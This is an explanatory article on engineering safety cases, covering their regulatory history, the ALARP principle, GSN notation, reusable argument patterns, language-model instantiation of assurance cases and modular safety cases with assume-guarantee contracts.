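# Reusable argument patterns for AI safety cases and the limits of templating

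## Safety cases and how their arguments are written down

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Companies that build and run nuclear plants, oil platforms, railways and aircraft write safety cases, often because a regulator requires it. Much of the reasoning recurs from one system to the next, so engineers reuse it. Since 2024, researchers and developers have tried to apply the practice to general-purpose AI models, which people can use for many tasks that nobody specified during development.

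Kelly (2003), in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management*, explains a very similar definition word by word. It says "acceptably" because absolute safety is unattainable, so a safety case has to compare the system's risk with a level that people will tolerate. It mentions "context" because almost anything can be dangerous if misused or used in the wrong place; Kelly, an engineer at the University of York, invites the reader to try arguing that a house brick is safe. He puts the most emphasis on "argument". The safety cases he had reviewed often contained hundreds of pages of failure analysis without explaining how it related to the safety objectives. In his view, a company with such a document may not have a safety case, even if the document is titled "Safety Case".

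### From nuclear licensing to AI models

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal use of safety cases to 1965, in Britain's nuclear industry. Under the Nuclear Installations Act of that year, with some exceptions, nobody may run a nuclear installation in the United Kingdom without a licence. The offshore oil industry followed after fire and explosions destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea on 6 July 1988, killing 167 men. Lord Cullen's public inquiry into the disaster made 106 recommendations. The first, quoted in *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (Thompson and Taylor, 2018), was that operators should have to submit a safety case to the regulator for each of their installations. Regulations requiring this took force on 31 May 1993, according to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator.

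Under the older prescriptive rules, the regulator specifies what to build and how, and an operator claims safety by complying. Under goal-setting rules, the regulator states the outcome, and the operator has to decide how to reach it and show that the chosen means are good enough. Kelly observes that a prescriptive requirement is already a kind of safety argument, made in advance by a third party, since somebody must have reasoned that meeting the requirement brings some degree of safety. On that view, the two regimes differ mainly in who does the reasoning. A template that one organisation writes and another fills in falls somewhere between them.

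The United States kept to prescriptive rules offshore. After the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in 2010, killing eleven workers, critics called for something closer to the British regime (Paterson, *The Significance of Regulatory Orientation in Occupational Health and Safety Offshore*). Whether the British regime is safer is harder to establish than its reputation suggests. For HSE's *The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 2005 (SI 2005/3117) Post Implementation Review* (2020), officials surveyed companies, workers' safety representatives and regulators, and the great majority thought safety cases were the most effective way to control major accident hazards. But these respondents work inside the regime, and a comparison of accident rates would be better evidence.

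AI developers have only recently taken up safety cases. The UK government's AI Security Institute made them a research agenda in 2024, and Feakins and colleagues note that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both included them in their safety frameworks, which are the companies' policies for managing severe risks from their models. Most of the attention has been on "frontier" models, meaning general-purpose models at least as capable as today's most advanced. The phrase "a stated use" in the definition is hard to apply to these models because the developer does not know most of their uses in advance.

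### Who writes, reviews and approves

For offshore installations, the owner or operator prepares the safety case, and HSE assesses it and decides whether to accept it. Running an installation without an accepted case is an offence. The operator must also submit any significant change to HSE for acceptance before making it, and must thoroughly review the whole case every five years. Similarly, a nuclear site's licensee must produce an adequate case for any operation that may affect safety, and the regulator's inspectors judge it without prescribing its format (Office for Nuclear Regulation, *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases*, 2022). International standards also call for independent verification of the underlying safety assessment. In *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, Hawkins (2025) makes independent review a separate stage, which a project may repeat several times while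 the case is being developed.

Operators have often paid someone else to write their safety cases. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017), the judge who led the inquiry into the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft, complained of consultants who wrote cases for military equipment they might never have visited or examined. He wanted front-line operators and maintainers to have a major role, since they know most about how people use the equipment. He also cited a railway inspector's evidence to an earlier inquiry that handing the job to outside consultants was "completely ineffective". Both men were speaking from cases that had gone badly, so their evidence doesn't show how often outsourced work is good. But the complaint matters for reuse, because an outsider with a ready-made argument can fill many pages without learning much about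 the system.

### Hazard, risk and "as low as reasonably practicable"

A hazard is a potential source of harm. *ALARP "at a glance"*, HSE's guidance for its own staff, gives the example of water on a staircase. Risk combines the likelihood that a hazard will cause harm with the severity of that harm. Residual risk is the risk that remains after engineers have put protective measures in place.

British law mostly requires residual risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The test comes from a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*. The owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and is excused from acting only by showing that these are in "gross disproportion" to the risk. In HSE's two extreme examples, spending £1 million to spare five employees bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending the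 same sum to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people plainly would not.

The weighting makes ALARP stricter than ordinary cost-benefit analysis, in which a company adopts a safety measure if the benefits exceed the costs. Under ALARP, the company must adopt the measure unless the costs grossly exceed the benefits, so a measure that costs somewhat more than it is worth can still be compulsory. The margin widens as the initial risk grows, but HSE has no formula for it. Inspectors usually compare what a company does with recognised good practice. Where the technology is too new to have any, they weigh the risk against the sacrifice from first principles. HSE expects that some hazards will eventually hurt someone even when the risk is ALARP.

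### Two notations for the same argument

Engineers originally wrote safety arguments in prose, and many still do. Kelly reproduces a passage from a real industrial safety case in which the many cross-references obscure the reasoning. Researchers at York developed the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) in the early 1990s to draw the argument as a diagram instead. The safety consultancy Adelard developed an alternative called Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE).

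Goal structuring notation (GSN) and Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE) are closely related. Adelard's *Goal structuring notation* and *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* use the same sample sentences to illustrate the main elements of both. "Unit testing is complete" can be a goal in GSN or a claim in CAE, "argue by considering safety of subsystems" can be a strategy or an argument, and a hardware reliability report can be a solution or evidence. GSN has three further elements for material that a CAE author writes into the text.

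| GSN element | Symbol | What the author puts in it | In CAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim, which must be true or false | Claim |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | How the sub-goals add up to the goal above them | Argument |
| Solution | Circle | A reference to an item of evidence | Evidence |
| Context | Rounded box | Definitions, scope, or a pointer to a document that gives them | Text within the claim |
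| Assumption | Oval marked A | A statement left unsupported on purpose | Accompanying text |
| Justification | Oval marked J | Why the author chose this claim or strategy | Accompanying text |

Two kinds of arrow join the boxes. An arrow with a solid head runs from a goal to whatever supports it, and one with a hollow head runs from a goal or strategy to its context, assumptions and justifications. The reader starts at the top goal and works down through sub-goals until each branch ends in evidence. Loops are not allowed, because a goal could then support itself.

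The three contextual elements look alike but have different meanings, which the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British professional body, defines in its *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021). A context statement fixes the scope of a claim and applies to everything below that claim in the diagram, so no supporting step may contradict it. An assumption also applies to everything below, but the author is openly asking the reader to grant it. A justification explains why the claim is there without changing its meaning. Hawkins, for example, needs three context statements for the top claim of a case for an infusion pump, "Infusion pump is adequately safe for routine use". One identifies the pump, and the other two define "adequately safe" and "routine use".

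Neither notation turns a safety argument into a proof. An author who draws two sub-goals under a goal is asserting that together they are enough to establish it, and SCSC states that using GSN does not make the assertion true. Both notations derive from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's account of everyday argument in the 1950s. Hawkins lists its parts as the data, the claim, the warrant that joins them, the backing for that warrant, the qualifier that gives the strength of the claim, and the rebuttals, which are the circumstances in which the claim would fail. The six core GSN elements include no symbol for a rebuttal, and SCSC added provisions for counter-argument only in the 2021 version.

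### A worked example: the control system

Kelly and McDermid's *Safety Case Patterns* illustrates GSN with a simplified argument that has since become a stock example. The top goal is that a control system is safe, and two sub-goals support it. The first is that the engineers have eliminated or sufficiently mitigated all three identified hazards (H1, H2 and H3). The second is that they developed the software to an integrity level appropriate to those hazards. An integrity level is a grade of rigour in development, and level 4 is more demanding than level 2.

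Three context statements beside the sub-goals each refer to a document. Reference Y lists the hazards from a functional hazard analysis, a study of how each function of the system could fail and what the consequences would be. Reference Z gives the tolerability targets, which are the acceptable frequencies of failure. Reference X gives the process guidelines for each integrity level. Below the sub-goals, the argument divides into five claims supported directly by evidence.

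| Claim | Evidence | Context it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| H1 cannot occur | Formal verification | Hazard list (Y) |
| H2 has a probability below one in a million a year | Fault tree analysis | Hazard list (Y), targets (Z) |
| H3 has a probability below one in a thousand a year | Fault tree analysis | Hazard list (Y), targets (Z) |
| The primary protection system meets level 4 | Records of a level 4 process | Guidelines (X), hazard list (Y) |
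| The secondary protection system meets level 2 | Records of a level 2 process | Guidelines (X), hazard list (Y) |

The evidence varies in strength. Formal verification proves mathematically that a design meets its specification, so it suits the absolute claim that H1 cannot happen, provided the specification describes the real system. A fault tree traces a hazard back to the combinations of component failures that could cause it, adding and multiplying their probabilities. The result is only as good as the failure rates used. A justification attached to H2 explains the figure of one in a million, the limit for catastrophic hazards. The last two claims are about how a team worked, not what it made. A team can follow every step of a level 4 process and still leave a dangerous fault in the software, and Kelly reports that practitioners usually regard such process arguments as weaker.

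The argument depends on the context more than the diagram first suggests. The first sub-goal covers only *identified* hazards. If the analysts behind reference Y overlooked a fourth hazard, all five claims in the table could be true and the diagram could look correct, yet the control system could still kill someone. An author can at least make this dependence visible by stating it as an assumption. SCSC's example of an assumption is "All credible hazards have been identified", but the control-system diagram does not include it.

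Whether the targets in reference Z are tolerable also depends on how many control systems are in service, which the diagram doesn't show. The limit for H3 is one in a thousand a year for each unit, so a thousand units that only just met it would together produce about one such event a year.

On reference X, SCSC observes that a reader could reasonably ask whether anyone has shown that levels 4 and 2 are right for these hazards. Holloway, a NASA engineer who finds diagrams unhelpful, rewrote the argument in five textual forms in *Safety Case Notations*, and one of them makes the gap easier to see. It imitates a school geometry proof, with a reason beside every statement. The only reason Holloway can give for the statement that the primary protection system requires level 4 is "Given". Holloway worked from a later version of the example, in which somebody had already fixed other gaps. Its top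 goal reads "acceptably safe" and has a definition attached, and H3, like H2, has a justification for its limit.

The engineers compare H2 and H3 with fixed targets and stop once they have met them. An inspector applying ALARP would also ask whether an affordable measure could reduce the risks further, which the diagram does not address. To answer this, the engineers would need a different argument, for which Kelly and McDermid supply a reusable pattern.

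## What an argument pattern is and how it is filled in

Engineers have often reused safety arguments by copying text from one project's safety case into the next. Kelly and McDermid found in 1998 that this was common and listed six problems with it. The most dangerous is probably inappropriate reuse, since an assumption that was true of the old system can be false of the new one. Copying also leaves no record of where an argument has been reused, so if someone later finds a fault in the argument, nobody can tell which other safety cases contain it. The other four problems waste effort and skill. Engineers overlook arguments they could have reused, managers cannot plan around reuse that happens by chance, teams argue the same point in needlessly different ways, and a company loses what its experienced staff know because nobody writes it down.

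An argument pattern, as Kelly and McDermid use the term, is a reusable fragment of safety argument with blanks to fill. It consists of a GSN diagram and a written description under a standard set of headings. The idea goes back to the architect Christopher Alexander, who tried to record what makes buildings and streets pleasant so that other people could repeat it. In one of his examples, a courtyard works if people have a reason to walk through it and anyone sitting there has something to look at and a view out. Software designers took up the idea in the 1990s and added the headings, and Kelly and McDermid then applied both to safety arguments.

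They insist on the description because people who see only a diagram are more likely to use the pattern where it does not belong. They suggest that, for safety, knowing where not to use a pattern may matter more than knowing where to use it. *OntoGSN* (Bueno Momčilović, Gallina and colleagues, 2025), a machine-readable version of the current GSN standard, sets out what belongs under each heading. "Applicability" covers the assumptions behind the pattern and the information a user will need. "Consequences" covers the work that remains after someone has filled in the blanks. "Implementation" covers the order of work, the known pitfalls and any terms a user might misread.

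Patterns vary widely in scope. Some divide up the top claim of a safety case, and others cover only what an engineer may conclude from one kind of evidence. A pattern about integrity levels can be used in many industries, but one about a particular nuclear regulator's principles applies only to the nuclear industry. *Safety Case Patterns: Theory and Applications* (Denney and Pai, 2015), a NASA report, lists about forty patterns from the literature and adds six new ones. It includes only the names of several of the existing patterns because the original source had withheld the details on security grounds.

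### Patterns, templates, reference cases and checklists

A pattern covers one or a few steps of an argument. A template is a skeleton for all or much of a safety case, and it may contain many patterns. Kelly and McDermid chose not to write templates. They wanted to give engineers elements and themes to adapt, rather than whole reusable safety cases or fixed rules.

A reference case is a finished safety case for a typical product in its class, such as an ordinary infusion pump. A manufacturer adapts it to its own model, but it has no blanks to mark where that model differs from the typical one. A checklist has items to tick but no argument. An engineer can tick "alarm tested" even if no one has claimed, let alone shown, that a working alarm makes the pump safe enough.

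Authors do not keep to these meanings. *Automatic Instantiation of Assurance Cases from Patterns Using Large Language Models* (Odu, Belle and colleagues, 2024) describes patterns simply as templates. The Assurance Case Working Group (ACWG), the SCSC volunteers who maintain GSN, use "template" much more narrowly. In their *Goal Structuring Notation Standard Changes from Version 2 to Version 3* (2021), a template is a pattern that leaves no claim undeveloped and that an engineer fills in from a table, to avoid drawing the same fragment many times. In the example, which concerns an aircraft engine's fuel-control software, the table lists three ways the software could contribute to fuel starvation and two ways it could contribute to fuel exhaustion, so a single goal in the template stands for five in the full argument.

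### The symbols for patterns

ACWG's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 2* (2018) kept the symbols for patterns in an annex. Version 3 moved them into the main text and defined "choice" separately from "option", because people had confused the two.

| Symbol | Position | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Words in brackets, such as {System X} | In the text of an element | A placeholder for a fact about the system |
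| Hollow triangle | Under an element | The author still has to fill in the placeholder |
| Hollow diamond | Under a goal or strategy | The author still has to support it |
| Hollow diamond with a line across | Under a goal or strategy | The author still has to do both |
| Solid ball | On an arrow | Repeat the branch below, as many times as the label states |
| Hollow ball | On an arrow | Include the branch below once, or leave it out |
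| Solid diamond | Where an arrow divides | Choose among the branches, for example "1 of 3" |

Filling in a placeholder ("instantiating") and supporting a claim ("developing") are separate jobs. An author who replaces "{Function Y} is safe" with "Braking is safe" can erase the triangle, but the diamond has to stay until there is an argument or evidence that braking is safe.

### Filling in a pattern for a dough mixer

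Kelly and McDermid's functional breakdown pattern has "{System X} is safe" as its top goal. The strategy is to argue that every safety-related function is safe. A context statement lists those functions, which the engineers might find through a functional hazard analysis. The goal "{Function Y} is safe" repeats *n* times, where *n* is the number of functions on the list. For an invented bakery machine with two such functions, mixing dough with a rotating arm and tipping the bowl with a motor to empty it, *n* is 2. The safety case's author must also support one of two further goals: either the functions are independent, or the interactions between them are not hazardous.

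For the mixer, *n* is 2. The two functions share a bowl, so the author cannot claim that they are independent. The argument becomes:

- The dough mixer is safe.
  - Strategy: argue that each safety-related function is safe. Context: the safety-related functions are mixing and tipping.
    - Mixing is safe.
    - Tipping is safe.
    - The interactions between mixing and tipping are not hazardous.

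Suppose a fixed guard keeps hands away from the arm while the bowl is upright, so mixing is safe, and the bowl tips too slowly to hurt anyone, so tipping is safe. But tipping swings the bowl clear of the guard, and if the arm is still turning, it can catch the hand of a baker scraping out the dough. The machine can therefore maim someone even though both claims about the functions are true. To support the claim about interactions, the engineers would need something like an interlock that stops the arm before the bowl moves, along with tests of the interlock.

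That claim takes up one box however many functions the machine has. Two functions make one pair, but ten make 45 and twenty make 190, not counting interactions among three functions. In a complicated system, the claim that needs the most work may therefore look like the smallest part of the diagram. The argument also depends on a complete list of functions, since an unlisted cleaning mode would have no goal.

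### The ALARP pattern

Kelly and McDermid print one pattern in full, which Kelly drafted in February 1997. It supplies the ALARP argument missing from their control-system example. Its top goal is that the engineers have addressed the system's hazards in accordance with the ALARP principle. The safety case writer must first supply five pieces of context: a list of the identified hazards with the risk of each, definitions of "intolerable", "tolerable" and "negligible" risk, and a definition of "disproportionate" expense. In their example, a project grades risks from A to D and treats A as intolerable, B and C as tolerable and D as negligible.

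The argument then divides by level of risk:

- **Intolerable risks.** The author claims that none remain. If there never were any, the project's hazard log is enough evidence. Otherwise the author has to show, for each one, that the engineers eliminated the hazard or reduced its risk. A hazard with a reduced risk then joins the tolerable or negligible group.
- **Tolerable risks.** Each hazard needs three claims: that it has to be present because of some benefit, that the engineers have taken measures to reduce the risk, and that reducing it further would require disproportionate expense.
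- **Negligible risks.** The author shows that each risk really is negligible, probably by analysing how likely the hazard is.

Suppose the control system's engineers had graded H1 as intolerable and H2 and H3 as tolerable. They could use their formal verification that H1 cannot occur directly in the pattern as evidence of elimination. Their fault trees would help to show that H2 and H3 belong in the tolerable group. But the pattern also needs three claims for each of H2 and H3, and the original diagram supports none of the six. It doesn't show why the hazards had to be there, what the engineers did to reduce them or what it would have cost to do more. A pattern has an advantage over copied text here because its empty boxes show what work is missing.

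Kelly and McDermid limit the pattern to settings where people accept ALARP as the way to weigh risks against the cost of reducing them, and where all five pieces of context are available. The definitions of the risk levels usually come from a regulator, a standard, or safety engineers' own investigations, including talks with customers. The description also warns of three pitfalls:

- The definitions may not cover every level of risk. If a project counts only grade B as tolerable and only grade D as negligible, a grade C hazard falls under none of the branches, and the finished diagram gives no sign of it.
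- The definitions may be hard to apply to the hazard list, for instance if they use deaths per year and the list only has "high" and "low".
- Without an agreed point at which to stop reducing risks, teams may put very different amounts of effort into risks of the same level.

Kelly and McDermid's pattern leaves a blank for the definition of "disproportionate", which they describe as a definition of cost-effectiveness, meaning the point at which further spending no longer pays. The British legal test, "gross disproportion", is stricter. A British engineer who filled in the blank with ordinary cost-benefit analysis could complete the whole pattern and still fall short of the law.

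The pattern also contains a mistake. According to the instructions, the hazard log is enough if no *tolerable* risks were ever present, but the diagram makes clear that this should read *intolerable*. A careful user will notice, but a documented pattern can spread a mistake much as copied text can, and to more projects. The pattern also has little track record. Kelly and McDermid say that patterns capture "successful" arguments, meaning correct, comprehensive and convincing ones, but this pattern's "known uses" section has a single entry, for an industrial press, and its "examples" section contains only "TBD".

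### Patterns as mathematics

Denney and Pai wanted software to fill in patterns, so they needed to define a pattern exactly. They begin with a finished argument, which they write as ⟨*N*, *l*, →⟩, where *N* is the set of boxes in the diagram, *l* labels each box with its type, text and status, and → is the set of arrows. As usual in GSN, the arrows may not form loops.

A pattern is ⟨*N*, *l*, *p*, *m*, *c*, →⟩, which has three additions:

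- *p* gives the placeholder in a box and the type of value that can fill it, such as a hazard or a requirement.
- *m* gives a range, *L*..*H*, for the number of copies of a branch that the argument may contain. An optional branch has the range 0..1.
- *c* gives a similar range for the number of branches that the author may pick at a choice.

An arrow in a pattern can point to several alternative boxes at once, so the diagram is a hypergraph. Arrows can also loop back, so that a requirement breaks down into smaller requirements, which break down in the same way, as many times as the system needs. Denney and Pai allow loops only if there is always a way out.

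To turn a pattern into an argument, someone has to fill the placeholders, pick a branch at each choice, fix the number of copies and decide how many times to repeat each loop. Denney and Pai define a pattern's meaning as the set of all finished arguments these decisions can produce. With *n* fixed at 2, for example, the functional breakdown pattern can produce arguments of only two shapes, one for independent functions and one for interacting functions, though the words in the boxes can vary without limit.

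The decisions go into a data table. Each column stands for a box with a placeholder. Each row starts with a "join point", which is the place in the argument where the new branch attaches. Suppose that someone extends the functional breakdown pattern with a goal for every hazard of every function. The table for the dough mixer might look like this:

| Join point | System | Function | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
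| None (start at the top) | Dough mixer | Mixing, tipping | |
| Mixing | | | Trapped hand, flour dust |
| Tipping | | | Crushed foot |

The program processes one row at a time. It finds the join point, makes a box for each value, copies in any fixed text that belongs between the new box and the one above it, and draws the arrows. The number of entries in a cell determines the number of copies, so "mixing" gets two hazard goals and "tipping" gets one.

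Denney and Pai sketch a proof that the result is well formed if the pattern and the table meet certain conditions. The pattern's loops must have exits, no box may end up with two parents, and any fixed text that repeats must lead to a placeholder, since otherwise nothing would distinguish the copies. The table must contain values of the right types in permitted numbers, with no gaps in the chain back to the join point. If the table is also complete, the program produces a complete argument; otherwise it produces a correctly built part of one.

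A well-formed argument can still be false, because the program treats the text in each box as a string of characters. Checking types would stop someone from entering a requirement in the hazard column, but not from entering a hazard the mixer doesn't have or citing a test report on a different machine. Denney and Pai don't claim otherwise. They expect the program to save engineers and certifiers the work of assembling arguments, so they can concentrate on choosing patterns, looking for fallacies and deciding what evidence they need.

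They also suggest that reviewers could check the short pattern for fallacies instead of the much longer argument it produces. That is sensible for faults in the pattern's own logic, which would recur in every argument built from the pattern. But a reviewer who sees only the pattern cannot tell whether it suits the machine.

The program also leaves out any box whose placeholder has no value in the table, and any choice that the data leave open. In the functional breakdown pattern, the two goals about interactions contain no placeholders, so no entry in the table could select one of them. Under Denney and Pai's rules, the program would drop both. For a dough mixer without an interlock, the argument would then go from two true claims, that mixing is safe and that tipping is safe, to the false conclusion that the machine is safe. An engineer could prevent this by adding a placeholder for each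 interaction. Denney and Pai also mention a possible design in which unfilled boxes stay in the diagram and keep their symbols. That seems safer, since a reviewer could see the gap.

Their tool, AdvoCATE, helps with the lack of traceability that Kelly and McDermid complained of by tagging each box with the pattern it came from. If engineers find a fault in a pattern, they can look up the arguments built on it.

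### Filling in patterns with language models

Somebody still has to read a system's documents and work out what goes in the table. Odu and colleagues tested whether language models could go straight from a pattern and some facts to a finished assurance case, the broader term for a safety case or its equivalent for another property, such as security. They found published cases for five systems, each with the pattern or patterns behind it:

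- ACAS Xu, which prevents drones from colliding
- BlueROV2, an underwater vehicle
- an infusion pump
- an instant messaging server
- a DeepMind system that diagnoses retinal disease.

The researchers rewrote each pattern as a list of formal statements specifying, for example, which goals support which strategy, and gave it to two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo. They ran nine set-ups five times each. The set-ups differed in whether the model also received an explanation of GSN, facts about the system, a worked example (usually the DeepMind case) and rules for reading the rewritten pattern. In one set-up, the model received neither the pattern nor any of these.

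They compared each result with the human-made case on three measures, each with a perfect score of 1. "Exact match" compares the characters, although the software gives credit for partial matches. BLEU, a measure from machine translation, counts shared runs of words. Semantic similarity is meant to compare meaning.

Without a pattern, the models did badly, and the median exact match was never above 0.05. Their output included made-up element types such as "Inference", and GPT-4 Turbo used the letter S for both strategies and solutions. With a pattern, the results depended heavily on the system. The table shows GPT-4o's median scores in the most successful set-up, which included the worked example, the facts and the rules but not the explanation of GSN. The last column shows the average rating two of the researchers gave these cases, from 1 (totally reasonable) to 5 (unreasonable).

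| System | Exact match | BLEU | Semantic similarity | Human rating (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 2.0 |
| BlueROV2 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.92 | 2.8 |
| Infusion pump | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.73 | 3.5 |
| Messaging server | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.71 | 2.7 |

Across the four systems, GPT-4o's ratings averaged 2.75 and GPT-4 Turbo's 3.05, both close to "moderately reasonable".

GPT-4o's exact-match scores for ACAS Xu were high with or without facts about the system, so they mean less than they seem to. Its median scores ranged from 0.74 to 0.85 with those facts, depending on the set-up, and from 0.82 to 0.84 without them. The facts presumably made no difference because much of the human-made case repeats the pattern's fixed text. The researchers had completed part of that case by replacing the word "System" with "ACAS Xu". The facts mattered much more for the infusion pump,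 whose pattern has 21 placeholders, compared with 10 for ACAS Xu. Removing the facts from the fullest set-up cut GPT-4o's semantic similarity from 0.81 to 0.37.

Many of the errors involved repetition. BlueROV2's pattern joins an ALARP pattern to another one, and some of its arrows have labels that mean "one or more". The human-made case has 24 elements. GPT-4o produced 42 elements from the same pattern and facts, and GPT-4 Turbo produced 18. The human authors had made three copies of one goal, but GPT-4 Turbo made only one. GPT-4o made three, but then developed two that the humans had left undeveloped. All of these results are consistent with the label. Only facts about the vehicle can determine how many copies the argument needs, and Denney and Pai's data table would have required somebody to supply them.

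The models also repeated goals under the same name and sometimes left pattern symbols in the finished case, so a reader could not tell which parts were complete. Both models are old, and current ones would probably make fewer of these mistakes. But all the human-made cases were public before the models' training ended, so the models may have seen some of them in training. Odu and colleagues concluded that models should write first drafts for human experts to correct. Odu's master's thesis (2024), also titled *Automatic Instantiation of Assurance Cases from Patterns Using Large Language Models*, adds a case study of Baidu's self-driving software and comes to the same conclusion.

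In *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation*, Ikhwantri, Lasa Ojanguren and colleagues (2026) argue that most systems for generating cases rely on what the model learned in training instead of the product's own documents. The resulting arguments can be valid in form but unsound, and better notation would not fix that. In their system, the model searches a company's files before it writes. They tested it with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on a wildfire monitor that has to comply with the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act. The system wrote 70 cases containing 356 items of evidence, of which 307 (86%) were linked to a document.

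As Ikhwantri and colleagues point out, that figure measures traceability, not whether the evidence is correct. They also trained a smaller model to classify whether one statement supports another. It was right 88% of the time on an outside auditor's records of the same product, although the test had at most 30 pairs of statements. The checker only compares text with text. If the company had tested an older version of the monitor or written down the wrong result, the link would still work and the argument could still pass the check.

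## Modular safety cases and the contracts between modules

A company that updates one part of a product has to find out how much of its safety case is still true. In an ordinary safety case, almost any claim may depend on the part that changed, so a careful engineer rechecks everything. Fenn, Hawkins and colleagues (2007), in *The Who, Where, How, Why and When of Modular and Incremental Certification*, describe what this cost the Industrial Avionics Working Group (IAWG), a consortium of aerospace companies. For all but the most trivial changes, the cost of recertification depended on the size and complexity of the whole system. It often approached or exceeded the cost of the original certification, though they give no figures. They wanted the cost to depend on the size of the change instead.

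Each aircraft function, such as the autopilot, used to have its own computer. In integrated modular avionics, several functions share one computer, and engineers can add, move or replace them. But regulators certified an aeroplane as a whole, as Rushby (2001) observed in *Modular Certification*. In *Concepts and Principles of Compositional Safety Case Construction*, Kelly (2001) pointed out that engineers would have to argue for every permitted combination of functions or write a new safety case for each one they used. Ten optional functions allow 1,024 combinations. Kelly proposed dividing the safety case into modules that match the parts of the system, so that engineers could replace one module without changing the others.

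### Modules, away goals and contracts

A module contains the claims, argument, evidence and context for one aspect of a system. Its interface lists what other modules may use and what the module needs from them. Kelly wanted the interface to include all the context, however deep in the argument it appears, because hidden assumptions make reuse dangerous. His example is the Ariane 5 rocket, which broke up on its first flight in 1996 after its engineers reused software from Ariane 4 that could not handle the new trajectory.

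GSN has an extension for modular arguments, which SCSC defines in the current standard. Its main elements are:

| Element | Use |
|---|---|
| Public goal | A claim that other modules may cite |
| Away goal | A reference to a public goal in another, named module |
| Module reference | A reference to the whole argument of another module |
| Goal "to be supported by contract" | A claim that some other module will support, without naming it |
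| Contract module | An argument that public goals in some modules support a goal in another |

An away goal is easy to draw, but it ties one module to a particular claim in another. If the second module changes, the first may have to change too, which modular safety cases are meant to avoid. With a contract between the modules, engineers can update the contract and leave the first module as it was.

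Kelly originally wrote contracts as tables. *Safety Case Composition Using Contracts*, by Fenn, Hawkins and colleagues, reports that when the IAWG tried this, the tables had no place for the reasoning that connected one claim to another, so the group wrote the contracts in GSN instead. In the paper's example, a module about applications needs the claim that the computer prevents undesired communication between them. The contract supports this with a claim from the computer's module about partitioning, which means giving each application its own protected share of memory and processor time. A context statement lower in the computer's module limits the argument to two partitions, p and q. The contract has to include that limit because the argument doesn't show that an application in a third partition would be protected.

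How much work the modules save depends on the change. Kelly considers a computer that runs two applications, A and B. The safety case has a module for each application, one for their interactions and one for the whole system. If engineers rewrite A and it still meets its contracts, they revise only A's module. If A now interacts with B differently, they must also revisit the interactions module. A new way of managing the shared memory could affect all four modules.

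The IAWG wrote a modular safety case for the software in a real aircraft's mission computer, alongside the conventional one. This showed that engineers could build such a case, but not that it made updates cheaper, because the group was still developing its process for recertifying changes.

### Assumptions and guarantees

Contracts between modules borrow from assume-guarantee reasoning, a method for checking software. Engineers state what each component will do (its guarantee) if its surroundings behave in a certain way (its assumption). They then check that the guarantees of some components satisfy the assumptions of others.

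Two components from Rockwell Collins' *Compositional Reasoning for Architectural Models* (2016) show how this works. Both assume an input below 20. Component A guarantees an output of less than twice its input, and component B guarantees an output of less than its input plus 15. If A feeds B and the system's input stays below 10, A's output is below 20, which satisfies B's assumption, so B's output is below 35. If someone later raises the system's input limit to 15, A still meets its guarantee, but its output can reach nearly 30. B's guarantee then no longer applies, even though neither component has changed.

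The reasoning gets harder when two components depend on each other. "A is safe if B is safe" and "B is safe if A is safe" can both be true when A and B are both dangerous. Rushby warns that such circular reasoning is potentially unsound. One remedy is to order the claims in time, so that each component's behaviour at any moment depends only on what the other did just before, and to show separately that both start out safe.

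Rushby worried more about failure, because engineers usually design an interface for normal operation and hazards can bypass it. The normal interface between Concorde and its tyres covered matters such as weight, heat and grip on the runway. But a disintegrating tyre could also puncture a fuel tank in the wing, and nobody could discover that by studying the tyre alone. Rushby concluded that modular certification is infeasible in its most general form. He thought it could work for software on a shared computer if partitioning limits how one program's failure can affect others. A failed program could then do harm only by supplying bad data or by performing its own function badly.

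Each component also needs guarantees for when things go wrong. Rushby arranges them in levels, with normal behaviour at level 0 and weaker guarantees at higher numbers. If a component has a fault of severity *i*, and everything it interacts with still meets a guarantee at level *i* or better, the component must also meet a guarantee at level *i* or better. This prevents a domino effect, in which one component's failure weakens a second component, which then makes the original failure worse.

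A contract between modules can easily leave out partial failures. In *Formal Methods and Certification*, Rushby (2008) describes an Airbus A340 that diverted to Amsterdam in February 2005 after two engines lost power and the crew found some fuel tanks critically low. Both of the aircraft's fuel-monitoring computers had faults, and the one that the system rated healthier could not send its output to the rest of the aircraft. Further backups did not take over because the computers indicated that at least one of them had not failed.

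### Two correct channels and a false total

Suppose a chemical reactor has two protective channels, each designed to shut it down if the pressure rises too far. Each channel fails once in every 1,000 demands, meaning occasions when the reactor needs it. One module proves this for channel A and another proves it for channel B. A third module multiplies the two figures and claims that both channels fail together once in a million demands:

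0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. Suppose that 5% of each channel's failures have a shared cause that disables both. These shared failures occur in 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005 of demands. The remaining failures coincide by chance in about 0.00095 × 0.00095 = 0.0000009 of demands. The total is about 0.000051, some fifty times the claimed figure. The combined claim is therefore false, even though both channel modules are still correct that each channel fails once in 1,000 demands.

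Engineers call the shared fraction the beta factor, β. If each channel fails with probability *p*, both fail with a probability of about β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)², and multiplying the two rates understates the risk by a factor of roughly β/*p*. That factor grows as the channels become more reliable. If the channels were ten times as reliable and β stayed the same, the true risk would be about 500 times the claimed one. Adding a third channel to the original two would lower the multiplied figure to one in a billion, but in the simplest version of this model, shared failures would still disable all three channels five times in 100,000.

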